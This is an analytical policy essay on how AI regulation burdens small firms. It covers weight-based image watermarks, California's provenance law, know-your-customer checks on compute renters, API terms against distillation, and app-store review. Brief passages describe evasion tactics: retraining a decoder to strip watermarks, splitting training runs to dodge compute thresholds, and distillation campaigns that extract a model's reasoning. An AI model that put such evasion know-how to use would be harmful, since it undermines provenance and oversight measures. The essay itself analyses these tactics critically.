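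Whether a watermark in a model's weights survives fine-tuning depends on what the user is trying to do. People who teach a model a new art style usually retrain an earlier stage and leave the decoder alone, so the watermark should remain. Someone who wants to remove it can retrain the decoder too. *Stable Signature Is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports doing this with little loss of image quality. A user could also swap in an older decoder that never had the watermark. A watermark in the weights is therefore useful for tracing pictures from ordinary users, but close to useless against someone determined to remove it.

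It also fits California's requirements badly. The message is the same in every picture, so it can identify the laboratory and the model but cannot include a picture's creation time or a unique identifier.

The law's disclosure duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a developer's analysis from August, argues that this clause either exempts open-weight models or leaves them illegal to publish, and that the text doesn't settle which. The first reading seems more likely, because the legislature softened other parts of the bill to suit open licences. Still, a company with lawyers can handle that uncertainty far more easily than a student who uploads a fine-tuned model.

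The licence rule was one of the parts that were softened. The 2024 law required providers to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled the marking. In June 2026, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are irrevocable. Kühn (2026), in *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, replied that GitHub had misunderstood the licences and that the models in question weren't free software anyway. Under the final version, a provider that knows of an identifiable offender can send a notice instead of revoking the licence. The offender then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. The provider has no duty to look for offenders, so the laboratory can probably comply by marking its decoder, linking to a checker and answering the complaints it receives.

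Hugging Face has a harder problem because from January it will be barred from knowingly offering a generator that leaves out the disclosure. Because the user threshold is gone, the rule plausibly covers every image, video and audio model on the site. Hugging Face could ask uploaders to attest that their model marks its output, run each model and inspect a few outputs, or block Californians from unverified models. The Build expects filters or blanket rules rather than careful assessment of each model.

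Hosting sites do have an incentive to remove obscure models rather than check them. If Hugging Face put the chance of a $5,000 penalty over an obscure model at 2%, keeping the model would cost it an expected $100, probably more than it earns from the model. Popular models from established developers would be worth a proper check. The word "knowingly" gives hosting sites some protection. So does their absence from the law's list of those for whom each day counts as a new violation, which covers providers, platforms and camera makers. Text-only models should be unaffected, since the disclosure duty covers only images, video and audio.

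### Will unsigned content look suspect?

Critics worry that people and platforms will come to distrust anything that lacks a signature, which would hurt independent creators and the makers of small tools. The Assembly committee's description of California's plan makes this seem possible, since it involves labeling all AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and displaying the labels prominently. SB 1000's author had the opposite worry, that if only AI content has visible labels, people may assume that everything without one is authentic.

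Whether a missing mark should make a picture more or less suspect depends on how many genuine pictures are signed. Suppose a fifth of the pictures on a platform are AI-made and generators mark 80% of those. If cameras sign nothing, about 5% of the pictures with no mark or signature are AI-made, so a missing mark is reassuring. If cameras sign 90% of genuine pictures, the figure rises to 33%. In general, an unmarked picture is more likely than average to be AI-made only when cameras sign a larger share of genuine pictures than generators mark of AI-made ones.

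Independent creators probably have little to fear from provenance requirements before the 2030s, unless platforms decide to penalise unsigned pictures sooner, as large mailbox providers did with email that lacked authentication. California's duty on camera makers starts with devices first produced in 2028, and people will keep using older phones for years.

The requirements could affect makers of editing software sooner. Any change to a signed photo breaks the link between the image and its record, so an editing app has to write and sign a new record when it saves the file. A signed photo cropped in a small app that hasn't passed the conformance programme will show no trusted history, while the same photo cropped in Adobe's software would keep its history. Photographers who sell to newspapers might switch to Adobe even if they prefer the small app.

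Building its own provenance system won't help a small app much. Another California law from September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), lets platforms ignore provenance data that doesn't work with widely adopted standards. According to The Build, C2PA is the only real candidate for such a standard.

### Thresholds and borrowed marks

The simplest way to spare small firms is a size threshold, which frontier safety laws also use. The Build guesses that California's threshold limited its law to about a dozen companies, all able to afford compliance. Its removal met little resistance, and the Assembly committee had no registered opposition on file in June 2026. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, supported the change because it wanted every maker of a generator to be responsible for marking. There is also a safety reason to cover every maker, because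 someone who wants an unmarked deepfake will look for a tool that the law exempts.

A small company that buys images through an API may also be able to rely on the provider's marks, and need to do little more than pass the files on unaltered. Rijsbosch and colleagues favour shifting the duty towards model developers, or at least those that sell API access, who would build in robust marks. There are few such developers, so regulators could supervise them more easily than thousands of apps.

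Buying images already signed by a large provider would cut costs for small apps but also tie them more closely to the large providers. Suppose a picture app pays $30,000 a year to obtain and run its own signing system. An open-weight model makes an image for 1 cent, and a large provider charges 4 cents for one that is already signed. The open-weight model is cheaper at any volume without a marking rule, but with the rule it is cheaper only for an app that makes more than a million images a year.

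A cloud company that runs open-weight models for many customers could remove most of that difference by signing the images itself. It would pay for conformance once and spread the cost across its customers, and an app could then change models without losing the provenance marks on its images.

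## Identity checks on customers of computing power

Some governments want cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent computing power. Most developers rent the chips on which they train large models, so such a rule can reach those who publish open weights, whom safeguards at an API miss. Whether the rule favours large firms depends mostly on how much computing a customer can rent before the checks begin.

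### The 2023 scheme and the 2024 proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model. Microsoft, which owns one of the largest clouds, had already suggested something similar. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting them.

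They thought a narrower control would work better than a ban on Chinese customers, because a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. Providers would report to the Commerce Department any customers who matched a high-risk profile, and would refuse large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive American technology.

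In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its own version of these checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one on cyberattacks that President Trump signed in January 2021 and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. It would have required American companies that rent out computers, and their foreign resellers, to verify customers' identities, monitor use and report to the government, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains.

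Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal based its identity check on whether a customer was foreign, not on how much computing power the customer rented. This difference matters a lot for small firms. Only the requirement to report AI training had a threshold, which the Commerce Secretary was to set later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that, without narrow technical limits, the definition of covered models could include any sufficiently large model. The proposal would also have let the Secretary bar or restrict foreign users individually or by country. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that the measures would be ineffective.

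The proposal seems to have stalled. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed half of its basis. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). This suggests that reporting was not already compulsory.

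Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has got further. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August. According to Baker McKenzie, the bill would allow the government to extend export controls to remote use of American technology where that use could seriously threaten national security. Officials would still have to write the rule.

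### The rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to supercomputing without waiting for the Senate. The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. In 2009 and again in 2014, the bureau had said that export controls did not cover renting out computing power (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

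The rule still controls the chips themselves. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. The threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that were already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

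The preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including a search for indirect Chinese ownership. In practice this is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, because an operator cannot tell which customers have a Chinese parent without asking all of them.

The rule's second part affects competition between cloud companies more directly. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian firm opening a data centre in Johor would therefore have to wait for a licence, while Microsoft would not. The exemption is open to American firms of any size, including a ten-person cloud start-up, but the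 largest are best placed to use it in those five countries.

The government's reason is the risk that chips or access to them will reach China. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. This suspicion is a serious reason to look harder at the region's operators, but it doesn't show that an operator's nationality is a good guide to its honesty.

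The larger effect is probably on model developers. Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and at least one of them, Moonshot, was already short of computing power. A rule that makes rented chips scarcer for these companies helps their American competitors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt, so the rule mainly burdens companies that train or run general models.

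But the licence applies to exports and transfers abroad, so the rule does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the American company renting out the chips to identify that customer. Some of the business that Asian data centres lose could therefore move to American ones.

### How a check would work

In the fuller scheme that Egan and Heim describe, the government first sets a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations a customer buys. Cloud companies can count these without looking at a customer's data, because they rent chips by the hour. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a customer would reach the threshold after 5.6 million chip-hours. With 10,000 chips, that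 takes a little over three weeks.

The provider tracks the customer's running total and starts the check before it reaches the threshold. It collects proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors and board members, and a short account of what the computing is for. For each person who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, the provider also collects a date of birth, a home address and the number of an identity document. It then checks all this against government registries and sanctions lists, and records whether it agreed to serve the customer.

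Customers who match a high-risk profile are reported to the Commerce Department. Some of the suggested warning signs are obvious, such as being on the Entity List. Others could describe an innocent newcomer: funding from an unclear source, a director who currently works with a research institution in a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than the best current models needed. A well-funded start-up with no public record that hopes to overtake the leaders might meet two of these three.

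A customer's stated purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Some cloud providers sell confidential computing, which prevents them from seeing the customer's data. Providers also can't tell from the number of chips whether a customer is training a model or running one, since both use a lot. Egan and Heim suggest checking how the customer wants the chips connected, because training needs much faster links between them. The provider would then not have to inspect the customer's code.

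A cloud company would need software that adds up chip-hours across all of a customer's accounts and subsidiaries, a way to verify documents and owners, staff to review doubtful cases, and a channel for reports. A very large company already has most of this because it has to bill accurately, catch fraud and comply with sanctions. If the missing parts cost $300,000 a year, that would be a negligible share of its revenue. A rental firm with 500 H100s, rented out 70% of the time at $2.50 an hour, takes in about $7.7 million a year, so the same expense would be about 4% of its revenue.

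### Who does the work

The three versions would treat the same four organisations very differently.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme, with a GPT-4-sized threshold | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large American cloud company | Checks its few biggest AI customers | Verifies every foreign customer and reports large training runs | Screens customers of its overseas data centres, but needs no licence for its own chips in the five countries |
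| Rental firm with 500 H100s | Almost nothing | Same duties as the giant, if it is American | Has too few chips to cross the 760-chip line, but needs a licence to import more if it is, say, Malaysian |
| University | Nothing, unless it trains a frontier model | Identity check if it is foreign | May need a licence for its own chips in the five countries |
| Start-up training an open-weight model | One check before a very large run | Identity check if it is foreign, and a report if the model is large enough | Has to show who owns it, and its landlord may need a licence if the owner is Chinese |

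The rental firm escapes the 2023 scheme because its 500 chips, all working day and night for a single customer, would need more than 15 months to deliver 5.6 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim accordingly expected their scheme to involve a handful of well-resourced providers, among them Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, and only a small number of their customers. If they were right, the scheme would be a rare safeguard whose fixed cost falls almost entirely on very large companies.

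A check at that level costs the customer little money. A start-up about to spend millions of dollars on chips can easily spare a few hours to provide company papers that it has already had to produce for its bank. The danger is delay or refusal. If a reviewer takes six weeks to decide whether an investor in Hong Kong is a problem, the reserved chips stand idle or go to someone else.

A foreign student is in the opposite position under the 2024 design. The student might rent eight H100s for a weekend, which costs $960 at $2.50 an hour each. If checking a doubtful document takes $300 of a reviewer's time, the check probably costs more than the cloud company's profit on the sale, so the company would do better to turn the student away.

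### Does a high threshold stay high?

The best argument for identity checks on compute customers is that a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. Egan and Heim estimated that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, and reasoned that anyone who could pay that could also handle the paperwork. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold when they wrote.

A fixed threshold falls behind the frontier, though. At $2.50 an hour, 5.6 million chip-hours cost $14 million, so a developer with less than a third of that budget can now afford the same number of operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. Egan and Heim expected the scheme to cover more developers as training runs grew, and wanted officials to review the threshold regularly.

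A review could raise or lower the threshold. Training methods improve, so a developer can get the same ability from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. Society may also get better at coping with capable models, which is a reason to raise it. Officials will probably find lowering it more comfortable, because they will be blamed if they raise it and then miss a dangerous model, while few people will hear about start-ups that filled in forms needlessly.

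Even so, this objection is weaker than it looks. If the threshold fell by a factor of ten, it would cover developers who spend $1.4 million on a training run, and a check that took $5,000 of staff time would add less than half a per cent to that cost. The cost becomes a serious barrier only if the threshold falls far enough to cover a student renting computing power for a weekend. The 2024 proposal set it that low from the start for foreign customers.

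The more damaging objection is that customers can evade the checks. Banks in the US must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. A developer can split a training run the same way, by training a model on one company's chips until it nears the threshold, then saving the partly trained weights and continuing with another company. Neither company would supply enough chip-hours to trigger a check. Moving a ten-terabyte file between them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

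Cloud companies could catch this by sharing information about their customers, as Egan and Heim suggest, but they add that antitrust law may restrict such sharing. There is good reason for this, because Google and Microsoft both rent out chips and develop AI models. Shared records of who is training what, and with whose money, would be valuable to them as competitors, and any small developer who wanted to rent a lot of chips would have to be included.

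BIS dealt with part of the problem by adding up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by moving some of its chips into the building next door. But the rule measures capacity at one moment rather than the total over time. A Chinese company can rent 700 H100s indefinitely without reaching the threshold, and in 11 months those chips can perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took. It could also rent from several unconnected operators. Because patient or well-organised evaders can get round both kinds of threshold, the checks could burden honest start-ups, which file the paperwork, more than the evaders.

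### What happened in banking

American banks have been subject to similar rules for half a century. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them. It would therefore be a mistake to measure a compute rule's effect from its first few years, when enforcement may be light.

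Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the US in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and has no reason to underestimate the cost. The 2024 federal budget set aside only $229 million for the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules, so private firms evidently do nearly all of the work.

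Small banks spend proportionately more on compliance than larger ones. *Scale Matters* (2016), by Dahl, Meyer and Neely, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports a survey of what community banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, spent on compliance, including staff, data processing, lawyers and consultants. Banks with under $100 million in assets spent an average of 8.7% of their non-interest expenses (roughly, running costs) on compliance, compared with 2.9% for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

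A threefold gap is large, but the figures cover all banking regulation, not just identity checks. They are also the banks' own estimates, and bankers who dislike regulation may overestimate their costs. Still, size probably matters in the same way for a cloud company that has to check every customer, since much of the cost of those checks would be fixed too.

Banks also avoid the cost by dropping customers, a practice regulators call de-risking. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, surveyed banks near the Mexican border and estimated that 80% of them (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or refused accounts for types of customer considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer scrutiny from regulators. The report also compared counties statistically and found that those with a higher risk of money laundering were more likely to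 lose bank branches.

The survey can't show how many of the customers deserved refusal. The rules are meant to keep criminals out of banks, and a bank may use regulation as an excuse to drop an unprofitable client. But the banks were describing decisions about whole categories of customer, so some honest businesses must have lost out. Similarly, a small firm that rents out computing power could stop serving anyone with a Chinese investor, and the November rule gives it a reason to. If officials add together every Chinese-owned customer at a site, 40 of them with 20 H100s each would put the firm over the threshold, and refusing them would be simpler than applying for a licence.

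American regulators have since tried to cut some of the repetition. FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to write into its rules an existing exemption that spares banks from identifying a company's owners again each time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026). The proposal would also require banks to collect more information about each owner, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that this information concerns immigration status.

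Identity checks on compute customers could be much lighter than those on bank customers, because dangerous training runs are large and cloud companies already measure them, whereas a small payment can finance a crime as easily as a large one. However, a compute scheme would start with less international support. Banks' rules follow standards that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, promotes worldwide. Compute has no equivalent, so a customer whom an American cloud company refuses may find a foreign one that does no checks.

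Identity checks also pose a greater risk to competition in computing power than in banking, because a cloud company may sell models that compete with those of an AI developer it turns away, while a bank doesn't usually compete with the businesses it refuses. Under any of these schemes, the cloud company could cite security as the reason for its refusal.

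## API terms that restrict rival developers

Some AI providers forbid customers, in their terms of service, from using their models to compete with them. These providers can turn away a rival developer by citing the contract, whereas a cloud company would need another reason, such as security. The AI providers defend the restrictions partly as safeguards, because a customer can use a model's answers to train another model that lacks the original's protections.

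### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer collects that model's answers to many prompts and keeps the best as training examples. For example, in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

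Larger campaigns collect reasoning and grades as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, so that its own model could learn the steps. It also had Claude grade work against a rubric, which gives a model in training a score to improve. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

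Distillation is legal and common. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. AsiaOne notes that the technique cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers who use it still need computing power.

### Contract clauses and identity checks

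Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own the answers they get from Claude, but they may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI has a similar restriction on training, with some exceptions.

Anthropic's wording covers much more than distillation. The company sells a coding tool, so a start-up that builds its own coding tool on Claude arguably offers a competing product even if it never trains a model. Anthropic doesn't seem to enforce the clause this way, since it sells access to several makers of such tools, but those companies depend on its tolerance.

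Anthropic can also suspend an account if it reasonably believes that the customer broke this clause. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A company that earns $6 million a year from a tool built on Claude would lose about $500,000 if it were mistakenly suspended for a month, and it would have no right to recover the money. A very large customer can probably negotiate better terms.

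OpenAI's identity check for its most advanced models, which began in April 2025, accepted documents only from countries that OpenAI serves, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said the check was meant to reduce unsafe use. It also made distillation harder, because it covered access to summaries of a model's reasoning, which are useful training data. An honest start-up could complete the check in a few minutes, but a consultant using one passport to verify three clients would have needed 180 days.

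### The bar on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it extended the refusal to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including any firm more than 50% owned by such companies, directly or indirectly. The rule applies wherever the organisation operates, so a games studio in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese group would lose access to Claude even if it had never trained a model.

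Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives security as the main reason for the restrictions, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. But Anthropic also openly aimed to protect American and allied firms, because it worried that these companies would use distillation to compete with them.

The bar cost Anthropic money, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The studio in Singapore can switch to another provider, so the bar looks like a poor way to gain market share, at least in the short run. It may also help rivals grow. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred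 companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to develop models.

### When Anthropic cut off rivals

In June 2025, Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, lost nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Users on Windsurf's free tier lost the affected models unless they supplied their own API keys. Paying users depended on the capacity Windsurf could still get from other suppliers.

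The purchase fell through in July. Cognition bought Windsurf instead and announced that the tool had full access to Claude again. Cognition makes a coding agent that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so Anthropic was apparently refusing to supply OpenAI in particular, not every company with a rival tool.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in late July 2025. Wired reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms, but promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

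Anthropic's reasons were commercial or contractual in both cases, and it did not claim that either company was misusing Claude to cause harm. Losing access to Claude probably mattered little to OpenAI, which could build a leading model without it. Windsurf was much more vulnerable because many of its customers specifically wanted Claude.

### The US advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the US government sided with the providers. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general, but describe it as the core of these companies' strategy.

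Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These errors don't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic had supported with its own account records, but they make it harder to judge how much each company gained. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

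The agencies' advice to American providers could also affect honest customers. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, but a start-up might do the same on the day its product launches. Heavy use alone won't reveal a careful distiller, since Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which is ordinary for a developer. Providers therefore have to look for similarities between accounts, and they will sometimes be wrong.

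Even a good detector would flag mostly innocent customers. If distillers hold 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others, it will flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 innocent customers. Anthropic has also tightened verification for start-ups, security researchers and educational accounts because distillers most often exploited those routes, which small customers also rely on.

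The agencies further recommend that providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Unlike a customer who loses an account, one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, and so may never complain. The agencies also recommend that providers share information about suspicious activity. This would help against a distiller who spreads requests across several companies, but one provider's mistaken suspicion could then lead others to suspect the same customer.

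China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The full reply, in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), also accuses some American AI companies of abusing their position through unfair terms such as broad geographic restrictions. In July, the ministry had flatly denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

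### Safeguard or protection from competition?

The case for treating a ban on distillation as a safeguard has four steps:

1. The strongest closed models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and their providers have added protections against this.
2. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to the copy.
3. It doesn't transfer the protections.
4. Preventing distillation therefore keeps some dangerous abilities from people whom no provider is screening.

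The safety argument for restricting distillation is strongest for hacking. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described targeted coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks, which are all useful to an attacker. The argument is weaker for biological weapons because a distiller can't copy instructions that Claude refuses to give, although better general reasoning might still help someone build a weapon.

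The protections are easily lost in distillation. Some of them, such as software that scans requests, are outside the model, and a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign developers strip out protections deliberately, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

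A developer chooses which protections to include in its model whether or not it uses distillation, and anyone can remove them once the weights are public. Distillation mainly changes how soon the developer has a capable model. Blocking it therefore improves safety by delaying that model, which gives defenders time to fix their software.

Providers may not be able to achieve even that. Anthropic found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan against distillation would worry Chinese laboratories much. A ban is also unlikely to stop a project that needs only 5,000 answers.

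The opposing argument is that the rules prevent ordinary competition:

1. Distillation is a standard technique that the leading companies use themselves.
2. Customers pay for a model's answers and, under Anthropic's terms, own them.
3. The terms forbid training models that compete with the provider, whether or not those models are dangerous.
4. So the terms block competition that would otherwise be lawful, including by developers who take safety seriously.

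Companies distil their own models, but that doesn't mean they should have to let rivals do it. Customers' ownership of the answers is also a weak argument for letting them train rival models, because they agreed to limits on how they would use those answers. There is a reasonable economic case for some protection, since companies would have less reason to pay for developing new models if rivals could cheaply copy every one. Governments grant patents for the same reason. Unlike patents, which expire, Anthropic's terms set no date after which a customer may train a competing model on old answers.

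The strongest point against the safety defence is that the restriction applies only to competing models. A customer who trains a competing model with excellent protections breaks Anthropic's terms, while one who trains a non-competing model with no protections apparently doesn't. In a help article, Anthropic justifies the restriction by warning that safety controls may be lost and by objecting to customers using its investment to build direct competitors. The clause is probably best understood as a commercial restriction with some safety benefit.

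### When worse service for rivals pays

Providers can also disadvantage rivals without refusing them access. Gaston Besanson's working paper *The Inference Bottleneck* models a provider that sells access to its AI model and also runs an app that competes with its customers' apps. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service each app receives, including speed, reliability and how much text the model can read at once. The other companies then decide whether to buy access. Finally, all the companies invest in their apps and set prices, and users choose between the apps.

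The provider gains by giving its rivals worse service than its own app if

αmS(1 − S + s) > pρη/q.

The left side is the provider's gain from users who prefer its app because of the difference in service, where α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the service, m is the provider's profit per user, S is its app's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the income it loses when rivals stop buying access, where p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival buys it and q is the quality of service that rivals receive. If q falls by 1%, ρ falls by η%.

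Suppose that α is 0.8, m is 0.5, S is 40% and s is 10%, which makes the left side 0.112. With the paper's values for p and ρ (0.15 and 0.5) and an η of 0.5, the right side is about 0.20, so worse service would lose the provider money. If η is only 0.05, because rivals can hardly switch, the right side falls to about 0.07 and worse service becomes profitable. A shared list of suspected distillers would therefore put any company on it at risk of worse service by making it harder to switch providers.

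In the model, a provider may also offer good service while other companies build products around its AI model, then let the service decline once switching has become expensive. Worse service also makes rivals invest less in their own apps, because they expect to win fewer users. These results depend on the provider having its own app to protect. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), the provider has no app, and policies that make its customers compete harder on quality raise its profits.

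These results are theoretical, and Besanson's numerical estimates need particular care. On a scale from 0 to 1, he puts the difference in service quality at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but only 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer app. He presents the figures as illustrations, but they don't follow from his formula, in which the difference equals the left side minus the right side. With his values for Google (an α of 0.8 and an m of 0.4), the left side cannot exceed 0.16, whatever the market shares. The condition for when worse service is profitable is more useful than his ranking of companies.

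As of April 2026, according to Besanson, nobody had systematically measured these differences using public data, and there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over rival tools. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse shortly before its successor came out, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power elsewhere. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson notes that an ordinary shortage of capacity could look the same. He proposes comparing speed and errors on identical requests sent through a provider's own app and its API at the same time of day, over several months. The comparison would be imperfect because an app adds its own instructions and search tools.

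His remedy is to impose duties on providers that compete with the many companies depending on them, are shown to discriminate, and have customers who would find it expensive to leave. They would have to give outside companies about the same service as their own apps, record how their assistants choose between tools, and offer fair terms without punishing customers who also use other providers. A provider that limited its strongest model to selected customers, as in programmes for vetted security users, would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and set out the conditions for wider release.

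Besanson exempts measures against abuse from the duty of equal service. That exemption would need limits, because a provider could quietly give worse answers to customers it suspected of distillation and call this abuse prevention. One limit would be to apply his conditions for restricted models to distillation. A rival could then train on Claude's answers if its own model passed a published safety test, but Anthropic would probably not agree to this voluntarily.

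## What app-store review shows

Apple has screened its competitors' software since it opened the App Store in 2008. It sells a music service, a games subscription and many other apps, and it decides whether iPhone owners may install competing ones. Apple publishes figures on its decisions, and courts have heard sworn testimony about its reasons, but no comparable record exists yet for AI model providers.

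### How Apple's review works

A developer pays $99 a year and signs each app with a certificate, which lets Apple trace malicious code to an account. Apple's software scans each submission for known malware. A human reviewer then checks that the app matches its description and requests only the access it needs. The reviewer would reject a tic-tac-toe game that requested health data, but would let a social media app use the camera. Updates go through the same process.

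Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions, of which Apple rejected 23%. Submissions rose 17% from the 7,771,599 in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*, when Apple rejected 25%. Developers can sometimes reverse a decision, but their chances depend heavily on what kind it is:

| Apple's decision in 2025 | Number | What happened next |
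|---|---|---|
| Rejected a submission | 2,093,244 | Apple approved 387,087 submissions after a rejection |
| Removed an app from the store | 166,899 | 26,305 appeals, 423 apps restored (1.6%) |
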